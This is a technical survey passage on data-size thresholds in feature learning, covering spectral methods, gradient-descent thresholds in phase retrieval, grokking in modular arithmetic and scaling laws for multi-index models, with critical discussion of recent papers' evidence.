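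The fourth-power ratio is 3 for a single Gaussian feature and 1000 for a feature that is ±1 in one example out of 1000 and zero otherwise. Since n grows in proportion to H⁴, the guarantee would require hundreds of times more samples for the rare feature than for the Gaussian one. The simplified formula omits this factor, so it may greatly underestimate the sample size needed for rare features.

The bound is proportional to √D(r) because the algorithm searches for individual directions rather than learning the whole matrix. With d = 1000 independent inputs of variance 1, the label-weighted matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries, each with an error of order 1/√n. The squared errors add up to about d²/n, but in the high-dimensional limit the largest error in any one direction is only about 2√(d/n).

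This difference separates Neural LoFi from kernel regression. Dandi and colleagues compare them on a label that is a quadratic function of a few hidden directions. Kernel regression with quadratic features estimates the whole matrix, and its fitted coefficients lie almost entirely outside the hidden directions as long as n is smaller than d² by a power of d. The top eigenvectors recover the same directions with order d·log d samples. For d = 1000, ignoring constants, this is about 7000 samples instead of a million. The result also applies to recursive feature machines, a rival model of feature learning that chooses new features from the gradients of a fitted kernel predictor. Their first update learns almost nothing about the hidden directions until the kernel predictor has enough data.

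### The scale is not the exact threshold

The theorem gives an upper bound on the noise. The learner has enough data when ρ is well above this bound. If ρ is below it, the actual noise may still be small enough for recovery, so the theorem gives a sample-size scale sufficient for learning but cannot prove that learning fails with fewer samples.

The example with 1000 equal eigenvalues shows how much the constants matter. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians and the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on only one direction. Mondelli and Montanari's eigenvalue equations, from the section on single-index models, give the exact threshold for the label-weighted matrix. For ρ = 0.1, the threshold is about n = 101,000, twice the predicted scale of 50,000. As with PCA, the outlier appears well before the signal equals the largest noise eigenvalue. The two become equal only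 at n = 400,000, so requiring the signal to be larger would overestimate the threshold.

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, came closer to a threshold by proving a two-sided bound for the ordinary covariance matrix of Gaussian data. When n exceeds the effective rank R, the expected error in the worst direction lies between two fixed multiples of λ₁·√(R/n). Noise in the unlabeled problem therefore depends on effective rank rather than the number of coordinates. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) adds that R can be much smaller than d when the eigenvalues fall quickly. But the multiples in the 2014 bound are unspecified constants, so it doesn't locate a transition.

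Results described as phase transitions can have the same limitation. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Thresholds for Identifiability and Stability*, compares a noise level of order √(d/n) with the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data constrain each parameter. The theorem guarantees stable learning if the eigenvalue is at least twice the noise level, and failure if it is at most half. Because the noise level falls as 1/√n, the theorem does not cover a 16-fold range of sample sizes between these conditions, although Huang describes the transition as sharp.

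### Predicting when features appear in CIFAR-10

Dandi and colleagues tested the criterion on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, which they divided into animals and vehicles. They first ran Neural LoFi on all the images and treated the resulting eigenvectors as the true features. From the same run, they calculated ρ, the remaining covariance and a predicted sample size for each feature. They then repeated the procedure on smaller random subsets and measured the squared overlap between each new eigenvector and its reference. They kept the random neurons fixed throughout and averaged the results over 100 subsamples of each size.

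For the six leading eigenvectors of a fully connected network, the overlaps rose at sample sizes close to those predicted. The predictions used no information from the smaller runs, so this tests whether a spectrum can indicate when features become learnable. The test also used images, which are far from the Gaussian data for which theorists know exact thresholds. However, the main text describes the theory as quantitative, while the appendix calls the bound "qualitative and not tight" and claims only to give the order of magnitude. The appendix is more accurate, since the predictions leave out the theorem's constants and logarithms.

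The reference eigenvectors are estimates, so a weak feature may still be partly noise at 60,000 images. Its eigenvalue will then tend to overstate the true signal and make the predicted sample size too small. Pure noise would also yield a predicted sample size. With many equal eigenvalues and random ±1 labels, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 2√(d/N) for N reference examples. Inserting this value for ρ gives a predicted sample size of N/8, or 7500 images.

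The subsamples also come from the same images as the reference. As n approaches 60,000, the two sets become identical, so every overlap has to reach 1 even if the labels are random. This effect contributes little to a rise that is complete by 6000 images, because the subsample contains only a tenth of the reference images at that point. A rise near the full sample size is much weaker evidence. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels, or with a separate set of reference images, would show how much the shared images contribute.

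A convolutional version of the experiment used 30,000 reference images and eight eigenvectors. Dandi and colleagues sorted the eight overlaps from largest to smallest within each subsample, because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can swap places, and they also sorted the predicted sample sizes. This always pairs the largest overlap with the smallest predicted sample size, so this version can test the approximate range of sample sizes but not the order in which particular features appear.

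The number of features that minimizes test error provides separate evidence, because it is based on prediction and doesn't require reference eigenvectors. Keeping too few features lost useful signal, while keeping too many added directions that mostly reflected noise. As the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 images, the best number of features stayed the same or increased. A falling noise floor would produce this pattern, but many other methods that balance signal against noise would show it too.

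### From a scale to a sharp transition

A sharp transition requires a sequence of problems in which the effective dimension at the top eigenvalue grows without limit. Many directions must share the noise, so that its largest eigenvalue settles at a predictable value. Finding the threshold then requires calculating the exact edge of the noise spectrum, including its constant, and the signal strength at which an eigenvalue separates from it, as in the BBP transition. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the shape of the spectrum near its edge affects both the threshold and whether the overlap grows continuously or jumps. The calculation must also show that the top eigenvector carries no information below the threshold, and an upper bound on the noise is not enough to show this. Showing that no other method succeeds below the threshold would take a separate argument.

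The feature's eigenvalue must also be well separated from those of other features. If several eigenvalues are nearly equal, the sample eigenvectors can be mixtures of the corresponding features, and the overlap with any single feature may stay low even after the learner has found the space those features span. Separate thresholds for successive features therefore require gaps between their strengths. As in the earlier models, there must also be no linear signal, because the algorithm's first step would detect one gradually at any sample size.

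The 1/j² spectrum does not meet the first requirement. Its effective dimension at the top eigenvalue is only 1.08 even with infinitely many coordinates, so there is no limit in which the curve could sharpen. If the feature with ρ = 0.1 lies along the first direction and the data are Gaussian, the sample average of y·(v·h)² has a standard error of about √(3/n). The signal is 0.6 standard errors at n = 108 and 1.9 at n = 1080, growing smoothly as √n. The first direction also has 61% of the total variance, so the top eigenvector often points near it even when the labels are random. The overlap with a feature along that direction can therefore be high before the labels provide any information about the feature.

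## Neural networks trained by gradient descent, and delayed generalization

The lowest thresholds in the earlier sections come from algorithms built for the problem, such as approximate message passing with a known link function. In practice, people usually train a neural network by gradient descent on a standard loss, with no initial information about the link. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates how much data this training needs.

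The model has Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on a few hidden directions. The learner is a two-layer network that combines the outputs of m neurons. Each neuron applies an activation function σ to its own projection of the input. The neurons' input weights start in random directions, and gradient descent changes only these weights, using the full training set at every step.

### Easy and hard directions

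A set of hidden directions is hard if the projections onto it always average to zero among examples that share a label and the same projections onto the other hidden directions. The directions perpendicular to the largest hard set are easy.

The single direction in phase retrieval is hard because the label, z², does not depend on the sign of z. When the label is the sum of two rectified linear neurons with projections z₁ and z₂, the direction of z₁ + z₂ is easy, but the direction of z₁ − z₂ is hard because swapping the neurons reverses its sign and leaves the label unchanged. "Hard" does not mean computationally hard here, since a spectral method can find the direction in phase retrieval once α exceeds 1/2.

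The gradient for each neuron is an average of the inputs, weighted by numbers that depend on the label and the network's current projections. This average can have a nonzero limit along an easy direction. Montanari and Wang cite an earlier proof that, under certain conditions on the network, a fixed number of steps gives a positive overlap with every easy direction at any α > 0. Along a hard direction, the contributions cancel except for a random error of about 1/√n. Montanari and Wang prove that the overlap with the hard directions is zero in the high-dimensional limit after any fixed number of steps.

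The weights keep changing during these steps. As with the averaging estimator in the first section, the random errors in all d directions add up to a length of about √(d/n), which does not shrink when α is fixed. Moving along these errors lowers the loss on the training examples without improving predictions on new ones, so the network overfits before it has learned anything about a hard direction.

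### Negative curvature in the training loss

After the easy directions, further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downward. If the weights have a small component along it, gradient descent makes that component grow. For a single neuron with output σ(θ·x), the Hessian is the average over the training examples of g·xxᵀ, where

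g = ℓ″·σ′² + ℓ′·σ″

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output. This is another weighted covariance matrix, like those that spectral methods use for phase retrieval, except that the loss, the activation function and the network's current weights determine how much each example counts.

Montanari and Wang prove that this matrix has a BBP-type transition. Above a critical α, one eigenvalue is negative and lies below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a positive overlap with the hard directions. Below this value, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues have no such overlap in the limit.

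The proof is difficult because the weights θ depend on the same data that appear in the Hessian. But each step of gradient descent depends on only a few linear combinations of the data. Given those combinations, the rest of a Gaussian data matrix is still random and independent of the training so far. The Hessian is therefore a matrix built from fresh data plus a correction whose rank doesn't grow with d. This correction can create outlier eigenvalues but cannot change the bulk of the spectrum.

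The result covers a single neuron and very wide networks, where the Hessian nearly splits into one block per neuron, but not networks with, say, five neurons. It also requires either a loss with bounded slope or both bounded labels and a bounded activation function. If the weights g are unbounded, the bulk of the spectrum can extend to negative infinity, leaving no edge for an eigenvalue to cross. Large labels caused a similar problem for the simplest spectral method in phase retrieval.

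Training does not choose the example weights g to make the hidden direction visible, so its threshold is generally higher than that of the best spectral method. Montanari and Wang illustrate this with a neuron that starts with almost zero weights and has an activation function that is quadratic near zero. Gradient descent then repeatedly multiplies the neuron's weights by a covariance matrix in which each example counts in proportion to ℓ′ at an output of zero. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones. If it becomes linear at an error of 1, it effectively caps every label at 1 in phase retrieval. Mondelli and Montanari's eigenvalue equations then give a threshold of about 2.1, four times the optimum.

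### One neuron on phase retrieval

In the main experiment, Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron on noiseless phase retrieval, using this Huber loss and a GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the rectified linear function. They ran 60 independent trials for each combination of d and α, with d = 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000, and counted a trial as a success if the final overlap was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around α = 6, close to the predicted threshold of about 6.0 and twelve times the algorithmic optimum of 0.5.

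The predicted threshold changes during training:

| Activation function | At the random start | After 10 steps | Estimated long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Quadratic, levelling off at 9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The second activation function is close to z² for small z, so this neuron nearly matches the correct link from the start. Its observed threshold also matched the prediction of 3.6, which is still seven times the optimum. In both cases, the early overfitting increases the data needed to find the hidden direction.

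A better starting point removes most of the gap. When Montanari and Wang started the GeLU neuron from an optimal spectral estimate, the observed threshold was about five times lower. Much of the improvement comes from the estimate itself, since a spectral method alone reaches an overlap of 0.5 at α = 1.33, by the formula in the first section. With so few examples, gradient descent from a random start could not find the direction, even though the neuron could represent it.

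Adding neurons also lowered the threshold, to about α = 3.5 with five GeLU neurons, although a trial then counted as a success if any one of the five reached the required overlap. When the width grew with the dimension, at one neuron per hundred dimensions, the threshold rose slightly. Nobody knows whether it would keep falling in wider networks at a fixed dimension.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

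The theorem describes the Hessian after a number of steps that stays fixed as d goes to infinity. The long-run threshold also assumes that training converges in this limit. Learning a hard direction takes more steps, in proportion to log d, because the overlap starts at about 1/√d and has to grow by a factor of about √d. Montanari and Wang hypothesize that the outlier determines what happens on this longer timescale, and they support this with a heuristic argument and simulations.

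The simulations cannot test the predicted threshold very precisely. At d = 4000, log d is only about 8, so the overlap can start growing before the early overfitting has finished, while the threshold is still below its final value. This would make learning possible slightly below α = 6. The stopping rule has the opposite effect. Each trial ended after about 1000 steps, or sooner if the overlap changed by less than 0.01 over 500 steps, so a trial just above the threshold could fail only because it was slow. The close agreement at 6.0 is good evidence for the theory, but these two errors may partly cancel.

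### Two-layer networks can learn with close to order d samples

A second result seems more favourable to neural networks. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial targets almost perfectly from close to order d samples, in about d² time. No method can improve on the sample count or the running time by a power of d, because recovering a hidden direction takes order d samples and reading that many examples takes d² operations.

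The training procedure has two stages. In the first, the input weights start very small and the neurons come in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's output is initially zero. With this initialization and an activation function that is quadratic near zero, each gradient step approximately multiplies every neuron's weight vector by the same weighted covariance matrix, as in power iteration. In the second stage, the output weights learn the target from the features on a fresh data set.

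The number of steps in the first stage, T, must be neither too small nor too large. If the strongest signal eigenvalue is 1, the noise eigenvalues are about √(d/n), so T steps shrink the noise to (d/n)^(T/2). A random starting vector has a component of about 1/√d along any hidden direction. The signal therefore exceeds the noise once n is about d^(1+1/T), ignoring factors that depend on the signal strengths. At d = 1000, this is a million samples for one step, 32,000 for two and 5600 for four. With too many steps, all the neurons line up with the strongest hidden direction and the weaker directions are lost. The best T grows as √(log d).

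Both papers trace learning to repeated multiplication by a weighted covariance matrix, and both find that a fixed number of steps is not enough at a fixed α. But Zhang and colleagues determine only the power of d in the sample size, and a twelvefold difference, such as that between 6.0 and 0.5, does not change that power. Their guarantee also includes a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d but can still be large. If the strongest signal eigenvalue is twice the weakest, this factor is about 80 at d = 1000 and 490 at d = 1,000,000. As d grows, the α in their guarantee therefore eventually exceeds any constant threshold that Montanari and Wang's theory could give.

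Zhang and colleagues also assume that a single weighting of the examples reveals every hidden direction at once, which excludes targets where the learner must find one direction before another becomes visible. The loss function sets this weighting. Under the squared loss, the matrix contains no signal for a sum of degree-4 Hermite polynomials, because the labels are uncorrelated with the squared projections. The Huber loss acts as a label transformation that restores the signal by limiting the influence of large labels, so the theorem covers this target.

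In one set of simulations, four neurons learned a target with two hidden directions of unequal strength. Zhang and colleagues recorded the smallest exponent p for which d^p samples were enough to reach a chosen test error, and p fell toward 1 as d increased. A threshold at a fixed α would produce the same trend. For example, if training needed exactly 6d samples (α = 6), p would be 1.26 at d = 1000 and 1.13 at d = 1,000,000.

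### How a threshold in α produces grokking

In grokking, a network improves early on its training examples but performs poorly on new ones for a long time before improving, often abruptly. Montanari and Wang's theory predicts this sequence without further assumptions. The network first overfits because the gradient provides no information about the hard direction. If α is above the threshold, the network's small overlap with that direction then grows along the negative curvature. The test loss falls only after many steps, when the overlap is large enough to affect the predictions.

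A run with d = 5000 and α = 17.5 shows both phases. The training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the overlap remained close to zero. After about 80 steps, the overlap rose to nearly 1 and the gap between the two losses closed. Repeating the training at other sample sizes changed the delay:

| α | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | No learning of the hidden direction |
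| 10 | Delayed rise after about 300 steps |
| 15 | Delayed rise after about 100 steps |
| 50 | Fast learning, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

The delay grows near the threshold because the informative eigenvalue gets closer to the noise as α falls. At d = 5000, the overlap has to grow about 70-fold from its chance value, which takes an average growth of 5.5% per step over 80 steps, or 1.4% over 300 steps. This is the critical slowing down described in the first section. The gap disappears at large α because the network cannot overfit much with 50 examples per dimension.

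Unlike the networks in the best-known cases of grokking, a single neuron with 5000 weights cannot memorize its 87,500 training examples. In the run at α = 17.5, both losses levelled off at about 0.6 because one GeLU neuron cannot represent z² exactly. The theory explains a delay between overfitting and learning the feature, not a delay after perfect memorization.

### The critical dataset size in modular arithmetic

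Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 while training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on small arithmetic tasks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeats the original experiment, in which the network adds two numbers modulo 97. The training set is a random half of the 9409 possible pairs.

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that grokking requires a critical dataset size. In their account, a network can fit the training set either by memorizing the answers or by computing them with a general rule. Memorization requires larger weights with each additional example, so it needs smaller weights than the rule below the critical size and larger weights above it. Above that size, weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks all the weights, eventually favours the rule, even though the rule takes longer to learn.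 They also predicted that a network that has already generalized can lose this ability if training continues on too small a dataset.

This critical size arises for a different reason than the threshold in phase retrieval. In Varma and colleagues' account, it depends on which of two solutions weight decay favours. In Montanari and Wang's model, which has no weight decay, it depends on whether the sample contains enough signal for gradient descent to detect. Measuring a critical size does not by itself provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

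Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, tested what happens below the critical size. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 107, and found no grokking from scratch when the training set contained 25% or less of the input pairs. With 20% of the pairs, doubling the training to 30,000 iterations made no difference. The network did generalize from the same 20% when they trained it partly to imitate the outputs of a second transformer, which had already generalized on arithmetic modulo 113.

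The 25% limit therefore applies to training from scratch, much as the threshold of 6.0 in phase retrieval depended on a random start. The comparison is inexact because the second transformer supplied information that the training labels did not contain. Singh and colleagues also argue that weight decay is not essential, since the imitating networks generalized without it, even as their weights grew. But a network trained from scratch on 30% of the pairs without weight decay did not generalize within 15,000 iterations, so their results better support the claim that weight decay becomes unnecessary when a teacher is available.

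Other experiments give different critical fractions. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, discussed below, puts the boundary near 40%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the pairs modulo 97. It describes this fraction as critical for producing the delay and reports that networks trained on more data generalize without it. These experiments used different networks, optimizers and amounts of weight decay, so modular addition has no single critical fraction for all training methods.

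### A transition or a crossover?

Bi and colleagues applied the finite-size checks described in the first section to addition modulo a prime p. They kept the transformer and its training settings fixed and increased p while varying the fraction of pairs in the training set. The first experiment used 13 primes from 53 to 251, with 50 runs for each combination of prime and fraction. The second concentrated on fractions between 0.36 and 0.46 and included primes up to 397.

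They measured how concentrated the network's internal representation was, rather than its accuracy. Their measure was the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the representation's five strongest directions to the variance in all the others. Networks that have learned modular addition usually represent numbers with a few periodic waves, which concentrates the variance in a few directions.

The curves steepened as p increased, so the first check passed. The Binder curves for different primes crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The spread of the crossing points narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019, with no significant drift as p grew.

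For the third check, Bi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the peak in run-to-run fluctuations. One was a power of p, expected for a transition, and the other was a curve that levels off, expected for a crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is based on the size of the errors plus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The power law scored better by 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. Both formulas have two parameters, so the difference comes entirely from the errors. If the fits in the second experiment used one peak height for each of the six primes, the squared error of the curve that levels off was about 16 times that of the power law.

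This is strong evidence against that formula. However, the formula cannot rise faster than in proportion to p, even before it levels off. The comparison would therefore have counted against a crossover even if fluctuations had first grown quickly and then flattened beyond p = 397. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative, not every possible crossover.

Another concern is the fixed training budget of up to 40,000 steps per run, with 512 examples per step. At a training fraction of 0.4, this allows more than 13,000 passes through the training set for p = 53, but only about 320 for p = 397. Bi and colleagues averaged their measurements over the end of training to capture its final state, but a run that would have generalized later is still counted as failing to generalize. Longer runs at the largest primes would show whether the critical fraction depends on training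 time.

Whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous is unresolved. In the first experiment, the lowest Binder value extrapolated to about zero for large p, which suggests a continuous transition. The second experiment gave −0.67 ± 0.11, and a negative value is typical of a discontinuous transition. But a discontinuous transition should also divide the runs into two groups, one on each side of the jump, and Bi and colleagues found only one group even at the largest primes.

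A network that gives each number its own input coordinate has d = 2p coordinates, so a training set with 40% of the p² pairs contains about 0.1·d² examples. If this critical fraction stays constant as p grows, the critical α grows in proportion to d, unlike in phase retrieval.

### How the delay depends on data and width

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured grokking time, the number of training steps before a network exceeds 95% accuracy on new examples. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Across those 297, grokking time was roughly proportional to

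(data fraction)^−2.04 · (width)^−0.27

with further factors for the learning rate and the amount of weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts the time by a factor of about four, whereas doubling the width cuts it by only about 1.2. The width exponent is uncertain, because Kataria tested only three widths, and its standard error is 0.10. The difference between the two exponents is still far larger than their errors.

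Data had a larger effect than width, which fits a theory in which the amount of data controls the transition. Under that theory, the time should grow without limit near a critical data fraction, whereas a power law stays finite at every fraction. Kataria's measurements do not distinguish between the two because they cover only four fractions, from 0.3 to 0.97. If the time were inversely proportional to the distance above a critical fraction of 0.23, a straight-line fit to the logarithms at those four fractions would still give an exponent of −2.0. Similarly, the phase-retrieval neuron has a threshold at α = 6.0, but its delay fell from 300 steps to 100 between α = 10 and 15, which would look like a power law with an exponent of −2.7. Measurements at fractions between 0.2 and 0.3 could distinguish the two descriptions.

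The fit also leaves out every run that did not generalize in time. If small training sets were more common among these runs, leaving them out removes the slowest cases and makes the dependence on data look weaker. Nearly all networks generalized when weight decay was at least 1.0, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. This agrees better with Varma and colleagues' account than with a threshold in data alone. In the 14 runs where Kataria tracked the weights through a clear delay, their overall size always shrank between memorization and generalization, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. Singh and colleagues saw weights grow, but they used a teacher and a different loss function.

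### Two conflicting measurements of gradient dimensionality

In two papers from April 2026, Ping Wang looks for a transition in the gradients themselves. Wang takes the gradient at one moment in training and treats its largest entries as disturbances on a random graph, where each node represents one of the network's N parameters. The disturbances spread to neighbouring nodes and can set off further ones in a cascade. The largest cascade grows as N to the power D, and Wang estimates D by comparing networks of different sizes. Independent random gradients give D close to 1.

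In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied small networks learning XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 when the bits differ. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the function to 1.20 afterwards. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) studied transformers learning addition modulo 59, and D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. D therefore crossed 1 in opposite directions in the two studies, although the XOR paper describes the modular addition result as confirming an "identical" signature.

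The later paper acknowledges the difference and suggests that both tasks are drawn toward a shared critical state at D = 1. A simpler reading is that D changes when a network learns, in a direction that depends on the task or the network. The transformers that failed to generalize in modular addition kept D above 1, whereas in XOR a value above 1 indicates success. Without already knowing which pattern to expect, an observer could not use D to tell whether a network had generalized.

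The XOR experiment is also not a case of grokking in the usual sense. XOR has only four inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, so there were no new examples on which generalization could be delayed. Both papers vary the size of the network and track it during training on a fixed share of the data, so neither tests whether grokking has a threshold in sample size.

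## Many features learned in sequence, and smooth overall error curves

A learner with only one hidden direction to find makes almost no progress below the threshold and fast progress above it. The average error of large networks, however, usually falls along a smooth power law, so every doubling of the training data reduces it by the same factor. A target with many hidden features can produce both kinds of curve at once. Each feature has its own threshold, which is lower for stronger features, and the average error sums the contributions of all the features.

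### A threshold for every feature

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study labels of the form

y = a₁·g₁(z₁) + a₂·g₂(z₂) + … + aₘ·gₘ(zₘ) + noise

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the projections of a Gaussian input onto m perpendicular hidden directions. The strengths aᵢ fall in proportion to i^(−γ), and their squares add up to 1. "Hierarchical" refers only to this ranking by strength, since no feature is built out of the others. In the main theorem, every link function is even, which rules out a linear signal, and has a degree-2 Hermite piece.

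For γ above 1/2, Defilippis and colleagues prove that the i-th direction becomes detectable when n is of order

d · i^(2γ)

Label noise makes the threshold rise this way. A single direction with this type of link has a threshold proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Feature i contributes about aᵢ² to the variance of the label, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls as i^(−2γ). The noise-floor criterion for Neural LoFi gives the same scaling because it divides by the square of the signal.

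With γ = 1, d = 1000 and all constants set to one, the first four features appear at about 1000, 4000, 9000 and 16,000 samples. The tenth appears at 100,000 and the hundredth at 10 million. The theorem doesn't determine the constants, which depend on the links and the noise, so these numbers only illustrate the spacing. If the links differ, a weaker feature may appear before a stronger one.

To show that no learner can do much better, the proof gives a hypothetical learner every hidden direction except the i-th. This learner can subtract the other features from the labels, which leaves a single-index model with a known threshold. A real learner lacks this information, so it needs at least as much data.

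A spectral method needs the same order of samples. It works with any bounded, increasing label weight that takes both signs, such as y/(1 + |y|), so it can be run without knowing the links, the strengths or γ. Because the links are even, the projections onto different directions are uncorrelated among examples with the same label, so each direction produces its own outlier eigenvalue. The method keeps eigenvectors from the top down until the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues falls below a cutoff of order 1/√d. In a simulation with d = 1000, 20 features and γ = 1.3, the outliers separated from the bulk one after another as α grew.

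Defilippis and colleagues also use this method to train a two-layer network in two stages. They run the spectral method on half of the examples and give each neuron a random combination of the recovered directions as its input weights. They then fit the output weights on the other half using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They prove that if the network is wide enough and the penalty small enough, its prediction error falls at the same rate as the lowest possible error in recovering the directions. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that predicts better. The training procedure replaces ordinary training of the first layer with an eigenvector calculation, although Zhang and colleagues found that the early steps of gradient descent from small weights approximate a similar calculation.

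### From steps to a power law

Suppose for now that the learner recovers each feature perfectly at its threshold. With n samples it has found about k = (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) features. The remaining error is the sum of i^(−2γ) over all i greater than k, which is close to k^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1). Substituting for k gives an error proportional to

(n/d)^(1/(2γ) − 1)

For γ = 1 the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In this table, the squared strengths are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, without rescaling. The last column gives the share of the remaining error that each new feature removes.

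| Newest feature | n | Error from unlearned features | (n/d)^(−1/2) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 0.645 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 4000 | 0.395 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 9000 | 0.284 | 0.333 | 28% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 0.221 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 1% |

The steps merge because they become smaller relative to the remaining error and closer together on a logarithmic axis. The second threshold is four times the first, but the 101st is only 2% above the 100th.

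The real curve is smoother still, because the learner doesn't recover a feature perfectly at its threshold. Well above the threshold, the squared overlap falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/(aᵢ²α). Multiplying this by the squared strength gives an error of order 1/α for each learned feature, whatever its strength. Together, the k learned features contribute about k/α, which follows the same power law as the error from the unlearned features. At n = 16,000, this adds 4/16 = 0.25 to the 0.221 in the table.

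If the squared overlap also grows continuously from zero, as in the BBP transition, the total error has bends but no plateaus after the first threshold. Defilippis and colleagues describe plateaus and abrupt drops, but their example has three features with strengths in the ratio 1 : 0.2 : 0.04. Successive thresholds are then roughly a factor of 25 apart, much further than in a power law with γ = 1.

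Once the learner has found all m features, more data only makes its estimates of them more accurate, and the error falls as m/α. In simulations with d = 2000, m = 10 features and γ = 1, the slope of the error curve changed near α = 100, as the formula m^(2γ) predicts.

If γ is below 1/2, the weak features hold most of the total strength. The error stays near its initial value until α is of order m, then falls as m/α.

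The exponent also changes if the links have no degree-2 piece. For a noise sensitivity exponent of 2, Defilippis and colleagues prove that the thresholds of approximate message passing (AMP) grow as i^(4γ). With γ = 1, the first four would be at 1000, 16,000, 81,000 and 256,000 samples, and the error would fall only as n^(−1/4). Based on an argument from statistical physics rather than a proof, they expect an ideal learner to keep the original thresholds, which would leave a statistical-to-computational gap that widens for weaker features.

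### Effective width

These theorems keep the number of features fixed as d goes to infinity. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) let this number grow in proportion to d, as in a network whose hidden layer is about as wide as its input. The label is a sum of k neurons with perpendicular input weights, plus noise of variance Δ. Neuron i has output weight vᵢ, and the squares of these weights add up to 1. The learner is an ideal Bayesian that knows everything except the k directions.

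The activation function has no degree-2 Hermite term, which is true of any odd function, such as tanh. It may have a linear term, but this doesn't help the learner tell the neurons apart, because the linear terms of all the neurons add up to a function of one combined direction. The learner can estimate this function and subtract it.

According to their calculation, the learner recovers feature i if

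(n/d)·vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ*

where ε is the learner's own prediction error and λ* is a constant that depends on the activation function. The error appears in the denominator because everything the learner cannot yet predict acts as noise on feature i. Learning one feature therefore makes the others slightly easier to find. When all the features are equally strong, this feedback can give the equations several solutions. If the learner knows none of the features, they hide one another, and if it knows all of them, there is little noise left to hide any.

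Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features that satisfy the condition the effective width, k_c. For strengths that fall as i^(−γ) with γ above 1/2, it grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) until it reaches k. The prediction error is of order

k_c · d/n

because each learned feature has d unknown weights and contributes an error of order d/n, while the unlearned features contribute no more than this in total. With d = 1000, k = 500, γ = 1 and constants set to one, 100,000 samples give an effective width of 10 and an error of 0.1. The effective width reaches 500 only at 250 million samples, after which the error falls as 1/n.

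These results are not proved. The derivation isolates one feature, subtracts the learner's average prediction for all the others, and treats the remainder as independent Gaussian noise. It also assumes that each estimated feature overlaps almost entirely with its true direction, and that n is much larger than d. When feature strengths follow a power law, the strongest features cross their thresholds while n is still of order d, so the calculation is less reliable for them than for later features.

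Nguyen and Barbier tested the predictions at d = 200 with 100 tanh neurons, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample directions that fit the data. The overlaps and errors closely matched the theory for several patterns of strengths. But they started the sampler with the first k_c directions already correct, because a random start might take exponentially long to find them. The agreement therefore supports the predicted accuracy of the learned features, but not their predicted number.

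A separate experiment trained networks of the same size from scratch with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. For γ = 1, the error followed the predicted slopes of −1/2 and then −1 as n grew. With limited data, networks near the effective width outperformed networks with all 100 neurons, which overfitted directions that the data could not determine. Even with the most data, the networks did not learn the weakest 5% or so of the features.

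### Why some features jump and others do not

For a feature with signal-to-noise ratio λ, the ideal learner's squared overlap q is the value that maximizes

λ·(c₁q + c₂q² + c₃q³ + …) + q + log(1 − q)

where cⱼ is the variance of the activation function's degree-j piece. This is the weak-signal form of the Bayesian score from the section on single-index models. Near zero, the terms after the bracket are close to −q²/2.

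If c₁ is positive, the linear term outweighs −q²/2 at small q for any λ, so there is no threshold. This is the case for a single rectified linear neuron. If the lowest piece has degree 2, its term and −q²/2 are both quadratic, and q = 0 stops being a peak when λ passes 1/(2c₂). For the absolute value, the overlap grows continuously from zero once λ passes this point.

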